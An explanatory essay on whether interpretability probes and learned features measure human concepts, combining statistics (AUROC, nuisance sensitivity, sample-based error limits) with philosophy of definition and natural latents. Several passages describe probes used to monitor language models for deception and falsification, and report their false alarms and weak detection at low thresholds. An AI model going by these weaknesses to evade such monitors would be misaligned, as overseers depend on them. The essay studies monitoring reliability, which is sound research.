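# Can neural-network probes and features stand in for high-level concepts?

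## What are probes and learned features, and what is claimed for them?

Probes and learned features are tools for reading information from a neural network's internal computations. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a label, such as whether a film review is favourable, from the numbers the network computes while processing the review. A feature is a direction or unit in the space of those numbers that researchers propose represents one concept, and they often find it without labels. Both tools give one number per input, called the readout. Researchers commonly treat the readout as a measurement of a target concept such as truth, sentiment or deception.

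According to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the earliest studies of this kind date from about 2015 and looked for grammatical and semantic properties in word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the idea to image-recognition networks and compared its probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. In one of these networks, ResNet-50, the probes' error on unseen images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. The comparison assumes a link between a probe's readout and its concept, but only a set of labelled examples provides that link, whereas physics connects the height of a mercury column with temperature.

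### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called the activation, h. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, h has 2,304 entries, so each activation is a point in a 2,304-dimensional space. Researchers choose a layer, then either read the activation at one position or average the activations over all positions in the text.

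Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express the activation after a given layer as the vector for the input plus everything the layers so far have added. Information from an early layer can therefore stay in the total, where a probe can find it, even if no later layer uses it.

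### Linear probes

The most common probe is linear. Its score for an activation h is

s(h) = w·h + b,

where w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. To compute the score, one multiplies matching entries of w and h, adds up the products and then adds b. If activations had only two entries, then h = (2, 1), w = (1, −1) and b = 0.5 would give s = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score rises as h moves along it. A score above zero counts as a prediction that the label applies.

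To train the probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, such as y = +1 for favourable reviews and y = −1 for unfavourable ones. They run the network on these texts, store the activations, and choose w and b to minimise the average logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·s)). The network's weights stay fixed. A favourable review with a score of 3 has a loss of about 0.05, while one with a score of −3 has a loss of about 3.05, so training adjusts w and b mainly to correct confident mistakes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, fits its linear probes in essentially this way at six depths of a model, with y = +1 for falsehoods.

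Finally, the researchers test the probe on labelled texts kept out of training. The probe's success rate on these texts measures decodability. Belinkov points out that this rate depends on the choice of probe and the probing dataset as well as on the network.

### Difference-of-means directions

A simpler recipe needs no fitting. Researchers average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

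w = (mean of h over positives) − (mean of h over negatives).

The result points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other, and w·h again gives a score.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) computed a difference-of-means direction from one-line film reviews built around positive or negative adjectives. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, it was almost parallel to the direction of a logistic-regression probe, with a cosine similarity of 99.1% (100% means parallel and 0% perpendicular). The two directions still behaved somewhat differently on ordinary web text. When GPT-4 judged the sentiment of the tokens with the most extreme scores on each direction, its judgments matched the probe's direction for 89% of the tokens and the difference of means for 80%.

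A direction of this kind is an average, and individual cases can differ in many other ways. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe 221 events with a good and with a bad outcome, each in eight styles that varied the tone or the intended reader. Averaged over events, the shift in activations from bad to good pointed nearly the same way in every style, with cosines of 0.953 to 0.975 in three models. For a single pair of texts, however, this shared sentiment direction accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of the difference, so it omits most of what changes in an activation when a text turns from negative to positive. Part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and readership.

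### Features learned without labels

Probes and differences of means both start from a concept that a researcher picked in advance. Inspecting the network's individual units, its neurons, is not a simple alternative, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars.

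Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a neural network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. A space with n dimensions can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these directions to store features, which interfere with one another only slightly if few are active at once. In the smallest demonstration, a toy network stored five rarely active features in two dimensions, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Where superposition occurs, the meaningful units are directions that involve multiple neurons, so a researcher has to search for them.

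The sparse autoencoder is the standard tool for that search. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Following the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) in a slightly simplified form, it computes

z = f(W_e h + b_e) and ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

The code z has many more entries than h, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. In common versions, the function f sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the size of the entries in z. The penalty pushes most of these entries to zero for any given input. Each column of W_d is a feature direction, and the matching entry of z is its readout. One such dictionary for the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 features.

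Features are learned without labels. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a feature is most active and give it a name that seems to fit them, so they find the direction before they assign it a concept. How accurately these names describe the features is a separate empirical question.

### AUROC

Studies of probes usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as one half. Suppose two favourable reviews score 2.0 and 0.5, and two unfavourable ones score 1.0 and −1.0. The favourable review scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.5 against 1.0, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means ranking no better than chance, and a value near 0 means the ranking is almost completely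 reversed.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding ten to each leaves it unchanged. It also does not measure how well a detector works at the threshold its operator has to choose. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of falsification cases, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

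### Decodability, measurement and use

A high AUROC can lead people to make three claims of different strength. *Decodability* is the claim that one can predict the label from the activations. *Measurement* is the claim that the readout reflects only the target concept, not other properties that tend to accompany it. *Use* is the claim that the network's later computations draw on the concept.

The field's vocabulary doesn't clearly separate these claims. Bereska and Gavves define features as units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors, a definition that does not refer to human concepts. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, so anyone who calls a direction a feature in their sense is already claiming that the model uses it.

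A probe can decode sentiment without measuring it. Suppose a probe gives a review one point for being favourable and half a point for containing the word "I". Favourable reviews score 1.5 with the word and 1 without it, and unfavourable ones score 0.5 and 0. Every favourable review outranks every unfavourable one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But inserting "I" raises the score half as much as turning an unfavourable review into a favourable one, so the score fails as a measure of sentiment.

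Klein makes this argument in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), and he also found a milder version in practice. He trained probes to detect negative sentiment in Amazon reviews, selected so that 90% of the negative reviews but only 10% of the positive ones were in the first person. Among the Qwen2.5-7B probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best (0.993), adding or removing a first-person reference shifted the score by 11–22% of the average gap between negative and positive reviews. The systematic shift mostly disappeared when first-person wording and sentiment were unrelated in the training data.

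Even if a probe measures only sentiment, the network may not use sentiment in the task at hand. If a review breaks off after "directed by", for example, the next word is a name whether or not the reviewer liked the film. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested a difference-of-means sentiment probe on Gemma-2-2B that was 80.1% accurate on held-out film reviews. They removed internal features that contributed to the probe's score but not to the choice of next token. The average score fell from +28.3 to −12.1, but the most likely next token never changed. The probe did not measure sentiment alone, since one of its most informative features was about equally active on positive and negative reviews. The experiment therefore shows that a probe's score can change sharply while the most likely next token stays the same, as we would expect if the network did not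 use the concept a probe measured.

Whether a network uses a direction also depends on the task. Tigges and colleagues had a model classify the sentiment of film-review sentences. When they removed the sentiment direction from its activations, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy, so on this task it did use the direction or something closely connected to it.

### What people do with readouts

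The difference between these claims matters because developers and researchers want to act on readouts, for example to monitor a model for deception. A linear probe takes little compute to run, since the model computes the activations anyway, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for earlier probes on held-out cases of strategic deception. But a probe that detects something merely correlated with deception in its training examples will flag honest answers and miss other kinds of lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that deception probes do raise false alarms on honest responses, even in simple scenarios. It also found that the choice of contrasting instructions used to produce the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every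 such probe measures one thing called deception.

Auditors looking for bias face a related problem. Klein also trained probes to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', using data in which gender and occupation were strongly correlated. He then changed only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. Among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best (0.998), this moved the occupation score in Qwen2.5-7B by 9–42% of the surgeon–nurse gap. That shift might reflect a bias the probe learned from its training examples rather than the model's own bias. Decodability is enough to answer the narrower question of whether sensitive information is present in the activations at all, which Barez and colleagues list among the proper uses of probing.

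To explain a model's behaviour, one must also show that the model uses the information that a probe or feature picks out. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the most ambitious hope of this kind, which is to list all of a model's features in terms that people understand and use the list to guarantee that the model will not deceive. That guarantee would require the names on the list to fit the features even in situations that nobody has examined.

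### Extension and definition

The extension of a concept is the set of cases it applies to. For example, the extension of "favourable review" is the set of all favourable reviews. Two concepts are co-extensive over a domain, which is a stated set of inputs, if they apply to exactly the same inputs in that domain.

A concept's definition, which philosophers also call its intension, is the condition a case must meet for the concept to apply. "Review whose writer liked the product" and "review with four or five stars" state different conditions, even if they pick out exactly the same reviews in one shop's archive.

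## When do a feature and a concept count as the same variable?

Suppose a probe's readout matches the concept "review whose writer liked the product" on every review in a shop's archive. Whether the readout and the concept are the same variable depends on what "same" means, and people can mean at least seven things by it. The weakest is a statistical association in the data at hand, and the strictest is a shared definition. Below, F(x) is the value of a readout on an input x, and C(x) is the value of the concept, usually 1 if the concept applies to x and 0 if it doesn't.

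### Correlation and thresholds

F and C correlate if inputs with a higher F tend to have a higher C. The usual measure is

r = cov(F, C) / (σ_F · σ_C),

where the covariance, cov, is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means, and σ is a standard deviation. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a researcher might require at least 0.8.

The score from the previous section, which gives a review one point for being favourable and half a point for containing the word "I", passes this test:

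| Kind of review | C (favourable) | Score s | 1 if s > 0.75, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, with "I" | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Favourable, without "I" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unfavourable, with "I" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unfavourable, without "I" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four kinds of review are equally common, r is 0.89. But the score equals C in only two of the four rows, because the word "I" adds half a point in the other two. Cutting the score at 0.75 removes the effect of that half point, so the last column equals C in every row. The thresholded score therefore meets a standard of exact equality that the graded score fails. With a cut at 0.4, unfavourable reviews containing "I" would count as favourable, and the thresholded score would no longer always equal C.

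If the AUROC is 1, some threshold on the score perfectly separates cases where the concept is present from cases where it is absent, whatever else the score responds to. Thresholding doesn't help if the concept comes in degrees. If C is how much the writer liked the product on a scale from 0 to 10, a readout with only two values can't equal it.

### From a sample to all possible inputs

Four further standards use the same equation, F(x) = C(x), and differ only in the inputs for which it has to hold:

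- Equality on a sample: F(xᵢ) = C(xᵢ) for i = 1, …, n.
- Equality with probability 1: P(F(X) = C(X)) = 1, where X is a random input from a stated source.
- Equality on a domain: F(x) = C(x) for all x in D.
- Equality over all possible inputs: F(x) = C(x) for every x there could be.

Let F be 1 for reviews with four or five stars, and let C be 1 if the writer liked the product. A mismatch would be an enthusiastic review with one star, from a customer who took one star to be the top mark. Let D be all the reviews that the shop's web form accepts. Which standards F meets depends on where such mismatches lie:

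| Where the only mismatches lie | Sample | Probability 1 | Domain D | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that customers write but nobody sampled | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Reviews that the form accepts but customers write with probability 0 | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| Reviews that the form rejects | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Nowhere | holds | holds | holds | holds |

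A test on held-out labels directly establishes only what is in the "Sample" column. Anything further is a statistical inference.

Two variables can be equal with probability 1 and still differ on part of their domain. Sometimes that part is negligible. If a temperature is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 40 degrees, "above 20" and "at least 20" differ only at exactly 20, which has probability 0. For neural networks, the part where they differ can be large. Freiesleben (2023) points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that even the best possible predictor is uniquely determined only for inputs with positive probability (or, for continuous inputs, positive density). On all other inputs, two optimal predictors can disagree. Some adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make a network fail, take their inputs from these regions.

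### Relabelling

Strict equality also rules out some pairs that nobody would want to tell apart. A probe that outputs −1 and +1 never equals a label that is 0 or 1 at the negative end, although the two carry the same information. A more lenient standard asks only that each variable be a function of the other:

C(x) = g(F(x)) and F(x) = h(C(x)).

Star ratings show what this allows:

| Stars | 6 − stars | Favourable (four or five stars) |
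|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The number in the middle column and the stars are relabellings of each other, because each can be worked out from the other. "Favourable" is a function of the stars, but it can't be used to recover whether a review had four stars or five. A graded score is related to a yes-or-no concept in the same way. The score with the half point for "I" determines whether a review is favourable, but knowing that a review is favourable isn't enough to tell whether its score was 1 or 1.5. The graded score therefore fails even this lenient test.

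Allowing relabelling gives a looser standard, under which a feature and a concept count as the same variable if each is a function of the other. This can be required to hold on a sample, with probability 1, on a domain or over all possible inputs. On a sample, the condition can be almost trivial. If every review in the sample has a different serial number and a different length, each of these is a function of the other there, even though they are unrelated.

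### Sameness of definition

The strictest standard is that F and C have the same definition, or

def(F) = def(C).

This isn't a claim about values, and two variables can agree on a great many inputs without meeting it:

| Pair of conditions | Where the extensions agree | Same definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Writer liked the product; four or five stars | One shop's archive | No |
| Creature with a heart; creature with kidneys | All actual creatures, by assumption | No |
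| Closed straight-sided figure with three sides; the same with three angles | All possible figures | No |
| Brother; male sibling | All possible people | Yes |

No probe can have the same definition as an ordinary human concept. A linear probe classifies a review as favourable when w·h + b exceeds a threshold, which is a condition on activations, whereas whether the review is favourable depends on what its writer thought of a product. Better training would not remove this difference. But a measurement doesn't need to share the definition of what it measures. People measure temperature by the height of a mercury column, even though the two are defined differently. The difference in definition still matters indirectly, because it means the two variables can disagree on new inputs.

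### The extensional and the fine-grained view

On the extensional view, a variable is only a function that assigns a value to each input in a domain. Two descriptions that assign the same values describe the same variable, just as "x + x" and "2x" describe the same function. "Liked the product" and "four or five stars" therefore describe the same variable over the shop's archive, though they may describe different variables over a larger domain. Once people specify the domain, they can check whether two descriptions match by comparing the values they assign to each case.

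The standard example of accidental agreement comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who compared creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys. Philosophers assume for the sake of the example that every creature with one has the other. Still, we can easily imagine an animal with a heart to pump its blood and something other than kidneys to filter it. The assumption fails for a dialysis patient whose kidneys have been removed, so the example works only for a suitable domain, such as species and their normal members.

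A closed figure with straight sides has as many angles as sides, so no possible figure of this kind has three of one and not of the other. Philosophers disagree about whether "three-sided" and "three-angled" are then two properties or one. Marshall (2022), in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, defends the view that they are one. According to the modal theory, which Stalnaker, Lewis and Jackson also hold, properties are identical exactly if they necessarily apply to the same things. This is the extensional view applied to all possible cases. On this theory, having a heart and having kidneys are different properties, but being three-sided and being three-angled are the same property.

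On the fine-grained view, two properties can differ even if nothing could have one without the other. One argument for this view is that the fact that a closed, straight-sided wire has three angles involves the notion of an angle, while the fact that it has three sides doesn't. Marshall objects that this argument assumes facts have parts the way sentences do. Facts might be more like pictures, and any picture of such a wire with three angles is also a picture of one with three sides. A competent speaker could accept one of the two sentences about the wire and doubt the other, but the sentences may simply present a single fact in two ways.

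### Sober's detector

Sober (1982), in *Why Logically Equivalent Predicates May Pick out Different Properties*, argued for the fine-grained view without relying on the structure of sentences. He imagined a machine that sorts pieces of wire with two detectors in a row. A wire passes the first only if it is a closed figure with straight sides, and the second only if it has three angles. In Sober's view, a triangular wire gets through because it is a closed straight-sided figure with three angles, not because it is one with three sides. If properties with different effects are different properties, then being such a figure with three angles and being one with three sides are different properties, even though no figure could have one without the other.

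The angle detector doesn't respond to sides. As Marshall explains, it would pass an open zigzag of four straight segments, which has three angles, but stop the same four segments once they formed a closed figure. It would even pass three separate pieces of wire with one bend each, which have six segments in total.

In reply, Marshall first asks when the wire's shape is supposed to have its effect. While the wire is inside the angle detector, only its three angles matter. Its being closed contributes no more at this point than its being blue would, so being a triangle is not the cause. Earlier, inside the closed-figure detector, two facts together lead to the output: the wire is closed and straight-sided, and it has three angles. Marshall doubts that the conjunction of these facts, that the wire is a triangle, is a further cause.

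If the conjunction does count as a cause, then on the modal theory so does the fact that the wire is a closed figure with three *sides*, because that fact is the same conjunction. Denying this presupposes that the modal theory is false, which is what the argument was meant to prove. A counterfactual test doesn't help Sober either. If the wire had not been a closed, straight-sided figure with three sides, it would not have been closed and straight-sided or would not have had three angles, and one of the detectors would have stopped it. By this test, being three-sided caused the output just as much as being a triangle did. Marshall also rejects a version with circles, in which a machine checks whether a figure has constant curvature rather than whether its points are all the same distance from a centre.

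The reply is convincing as a defence of the modal theory, because Sober's argument needs an asymmetry between sides and angles that the machine alone doesn't supply. But the machine still shows how different detectors can agree on every input they receive. An angle counter and a side counter agree on every closed figure. They would disagree on some open figures, but the closed-figure detector keeps those from reaching the angle detector. We can describe this difference without fine-grained properties if we consider all the wires that someone could put into the angle detector, not just the ones that reach it.

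For probes, the choice of domain matters more than the choice between the two philosophical views, because the concepts researchers want to measure seldom coincide with their competitors in every possible case. "True" and "widely believed" may agree on every statement in a dataset of simple facts, and someone who takes that dataset as the domain would then count them as one variable. But they disagree on some other possible statements, so the modal theory and the fine-grained view both count them as two.

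### From definition to extension, and back

A definition guarantees a shared extension. Elgin (2022), in *Definition*, writes the principle as

Def(F, G) → for all x, F(x) if and only if G(x),

where Def(F, G) means that to be F is, by definition, to be G. If a brother is by definition a male sibling, there can be no brother who isn't a male sibling and no male sibling who isn't a brother. Philosophers rely on this principle when they reject definitions by counterexample. Many deny that knowledge is justified true belief, for instance, because people can apparently have a justified true belief without knowledge. If a definition could hold without a shared extension, such cases would be beside the point. The usual view is stronger still and requires the extensions to agree in every possible world.

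The reverse inference, from co-extension to definition, fails. Hearts and kidneys show this for accidental agreement, since neither organ defines the other. Elgin reports that philosophers once widely thought *necessary* agreement was enough for a definition, and that many changed their minds because of examples by Kit Fine. The set {2}, defined as the set that contains only the number 2, provides a similar example. Being the number 2 and being the only member of {2} necessarily apply to the same thing. But the number is used to define the set, not the reverse, and co-extension can't show this direction because it is symmetric.

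The appeal to direction is open to doubt, because Elgin shows that the ban on circular definitions conflicts with four other plausible principles. Suppose that F is by definition G, and that the notion of definition itself has a definition, D. Then "F is by definition G" amounts to D(F, G). Since G defines F, we can replace F with G, which gives D(G, G). This means that G is by definition G, so any definition produces a circular one. At least one of the five principles must therefore be given up, and Elgin leaves open which. The step from definition to extension is the safest of the five, as Elgin knows of no independent reason to reject it.

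A set of labels gives some examples of a concept, which are part of its extension, but no definition. *Extensions and Intensions* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares explaining a word by example with explaining it by definition. Someone who points at a tiger and says "tiger" might leave the listener thinking of dangerous animals, or of yellow things. Someone who says "dangerous animal with yellow and black stripes" might make the listener think of giant hornets. A speaker also can't freely choose both the examples and the definition. Someone who points at a red light in the sky and calls it Mars has to find out whether it is a huge, red, rocky sphere. Researchers who train a probe on labelled reviews have pointed at examples, and they still have to find out which definition, if any, fits what the probe picks out.

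### Natural latents

Two systems may also arrive at their variables independently, with different internal definitions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when such variables must be relabellings of each other. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a latent variable Λ, which is a quantity that the agent uses to explain the observations but does not observe directly. There are three conditions:

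- Agreement: both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, neither observation provides further information about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either observation is enough to work out Λ.

A latent is natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Suppose two small patches of a bicycle photograph, X₁ and X₂, have only the bicycle's colour in common. The colour is redundant because it can be determined from either patch alone. It also mediates, because once the colour is known, one patch gives no further information about the other. Temperature is likewise a natural latent for distant portions of a gas in equilibrium, since it can be determined from any one portion and the portions otherwise vary independently.

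The main theorem is that a mediating variable determines any redundant one. Both observations contain the redundant variable, so it is part of the information they share. All shared information goes through the mediator, so the mediator must contain the redundant variable too. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is both mediating and redundant, and therefore each determines the other. Alice may record the colour as a word and Bob as a number, but it must be possible to translate either record into the other.

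If Bob's latent only mediates, it still determines Alice's natural latent, though it may contain more. This guarantee requires Alice's latent to be redundant. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates, so Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂.

The theorem tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result (whether heads or tails came up more often), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips of one batch leave on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's median, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, or 0.058 if one tracks the errors separately.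 There is no such result in the other direction, because the median shows only which side of one half the bias is probably on. The median is a thresholded version of the bias and has the same one-way relation to it as "favourable" has to a graded score.

The theorem has several gaps as a way to compare a person's concept with a network's feature. Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the observations are independent given this common value. Many concepts that people care about are unlikely to qualify. Either half of a long review may reveal whether the writer liked the product, but a lie can be a single sentence that leaves no trace in the rest of the text. The theorem also doesn't locate the latents, and Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents who both have them must still find out which words refer to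 which latents. Finally, the agents share only a probability distribution, so the translation between their variables holds with probability 1 under that distribution but may fail on inputs outside it.

The agreement condition is the most fragile of the three. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a blog post, describes two agents with different beliefs about a channel that transmits a million bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each leaves a tiny probability that the other is right, so about 50 bits of evidence would move either to the other's opinion. For the agent who believes in copying, the natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while for the other it is empty. Predictions that are close by this measure can therefore go with completely different latents. A commenter replied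 that the two agents have very different pictures of the world and ought to have different concepts, and that networks trained on slightly different data probably don't differ in this way. That is plausible, but before using the theorem, someone has to show what "nearly the same predictions" means for a given person and network.

Natural latents also have a weaker, probabilistic version, in which the observations need not determine the latent's value. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, researchers can test for it in a dataset by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The post's original proof that the weaker version guarantees the stronger one contained an invalid step, and a new proof followed on 11 August 2026.

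### Concepts without a fixed extension

All the standards that compare F(x) with C(x) assume that C(x) has a definite value, but for many everyday concepts the value depends on who you ask. Wentworth and Lorell rightly point out that people must share a lot, since small children learn new words from a handful of examples. But people who share most of a concept can still disagree about many particular cases.

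Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine familiar concepts, including plants, jackets and chess, in their own words. Participants also saw two pairs of descriptions for each concept and chose the description in each pair that better matched their own understanding. For one pair about chess, 112 people chose one description and 6 chose the other. For one pair about jackets, the split was 58 to 60. At these rates, two randomly chosen participants would disagree about the chess item 10% of the time and about the jacket item 50% of the time. Random answering probably explains little of this disagreement, because people who saw an item twice gave the same answer in 89.3% of cases, although some may have remembered their first answer.

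These choices concern typicality, and someone who finds one jacket more typical than another would normally call both of them jackets. The new figures are therefore indirect evidence about what people think falls under a concept. Four fifths of the participants were also not native speakers of English, though all reported high proficiency. On membership, Durstewitz and Buehler cite research going back to McCloskey and Glucksberg in 1978, which found low agreement about what falls under a concept. They also cite evidence that even experts in a field define its concepts differently, and that people overestimate how far others share their understanding.

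A person's definition of a concept doesn't reliably predict how they will apply it. Durstewitz and Buehler used a language model to turn each definition and description into a vector, then predicted that participants would choose the description closer to their own definition. These predictions were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using another participant's definition worked almost as well, at 60.6%. The method may miss part of what people meant, so their definitions and choices could be more closely related than these results suggest. Still, giving annotators a written definition is unlikely to make them all apply the concept to the same cases.

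Concepts also change over time. Freiesleben's example is "smartphone", which no one had a hundred years ago and every child learns today.

In practice, a dataset needs one value for each input, and its makers obtain it by choosing an annotator or a rule for combining several. Suppose three people judge whether three lukewarm reviews are favourable:

| Review | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Majority | Unanimity |
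|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good, but overpriced" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Does the job" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Better than my old one" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three reviews are favourable by majority vote and unfavourable if the rule requires unanimity, but none of the three people holds either view. A probe that reproduces the majority labels perfectly has the same extension, on these reviews, as one version of "favourable", and its labels differ from Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's on one review each.

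## What does high accuracy on labelled examples show?

High accuracy on held-out examples shows that a readout and the labels rarely disagree on inputs from the same source as those examples. Testing more examples puts a tighter limit on how often the two could disagree. Accuracy doesn't show what else the readout responds to, which has to be tested separately.

### What a perfect test rules out

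Suppose a probe matches the label on all n cases of a test. If it disagrees with the labels on a fraction p of all inputs from the same source, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p. With 95% confidence, the disagreement rate is therefore at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

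If a probe classifies 1,000 labelled reviews without error, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 errors per million reviews. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million labelled reviews with no errors.

The calculation assumes that nobody used the test cases to train or choose the probe, and that the cases are independent. Many probe datasets consist of a few sentence templates filled with different words. If a probe's errors depend only on the template, 1,000 sentences from 20 templates amount to 20 independent cases, and the limit rises to about 14%.

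The limit also applies only to data from the same source as the test cases. Suppose a probe fails on every sarcastic review and on no others, and 0.1% of a shop's reviews are sarcastic. A random sample of 1,000 reviews has a 37% chance of containing no sarcastic ones, in which case the probe would make no errors. On a forum where 40% of reviews are sarcastic, it would be wrong 40% of the time. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for harmful inputs were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources.

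### Two scores with the same accuracy

The score that gives half a point for the word "I" is one case of a general argument by Klein. Let T be the target, and let N be a nuisance, which is his term for an attribute that differs from the target but may be correlated with it. He compares two kinds of score:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1.

For example, let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service, let N be the number of dishes it praises, and let α be 0.5. As with the word "I", in a collection of short reviews where N is always 0 or 1, both scores have an AUROC of 1 and classify every review correctly with a cutoff of 0.75, although only s₂ changes with N.

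Now suppose that the same scores are applied to longer reviews, some of which praise two dishes:

| Service praised (T) | Dishes praised (N) | s₁ | s₂ | Is s₂ above 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| No | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| No | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Yes | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| No | 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes (wrong) |

A review that praises two dishes and not the service scores 1 on s₂, as does a review that praises only the service, so no threshold can separate them. If N is 0 or 2 equally often and unrelated to T, s₂ misclassifies a quarter of the reviews at the old threshold, and its AUROC falls to 0.875.

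s₂ ranks every positive case above every negative one whenever α times the largest difference in N is below 1. In the short reviews, where that difference is 1, every α between 0 and 1 gives the same perfect AUROC. Adding more short reviews would not change this, so the problem is separate from the sampling limit of 3/n.

Labels for N would reveal the difference, because among reviews that praise the service, s₂ is always higher for those that also praise a dish, whereas s₁ is the same for all.

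### Edits that change only the nuisance

The experiments on first-person wording in Amazon reviews and on gender in surgeons' and nurses' biographies are part of a larger study in which Klein tested how much real probes differ in this respect. He also used two other pairs of target and nuisance. In one, the target was praise or criticism of a restaurant's service, and the nuisance was opinion of the food. The other used Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the target and negation words such as "not" as the nuisance. The probes read activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over each text. For each pair and model, he trained 70 standard probes, using ten recipes at each of seven layers. The recipes were a difference of means, logistic regressions with different settings, and partial least squares, which first reduces the activations to a few directions. In the main experiment,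 target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training texts.

To measure nuisance sensitivity, he compared the scores of a text before and after an edit meant to change only N:

sensitivity = (average change in score when N flips) / (average gap in score between T = 1 and T = 0).

A sensitivity of 0 means that changing the nuisance does not shift the score on average, and 1 means that it shifts the score as far as changing the target does. The sensitivity of s₂ above is 0.5.

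Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits for an earlier dataset. A language model made the others, for example by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation, or "Would recommend" with "I would recommend" to add a first-person reference. Two language models then judged each pair of texts without being told which one was the edit or what should have changed. Klein kept only the pairs that both models accepted, which ranged from 41% of the restaurant edits to 93% of the gender edits. For comparison, he also made placebo edits by replacing neutral words with synonyms. Their median effect was only 0.01–0.06 of the gap between classes.

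The table covers the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best one's, within a margin of 0.01:

| Target and nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen / Gemma) | Equivalent probes (Qwen / Gemma) | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service; food | 0.966 / 0.979 | 9 / 8 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse; gender | 0.998 / 0.998 | 65 / 61 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
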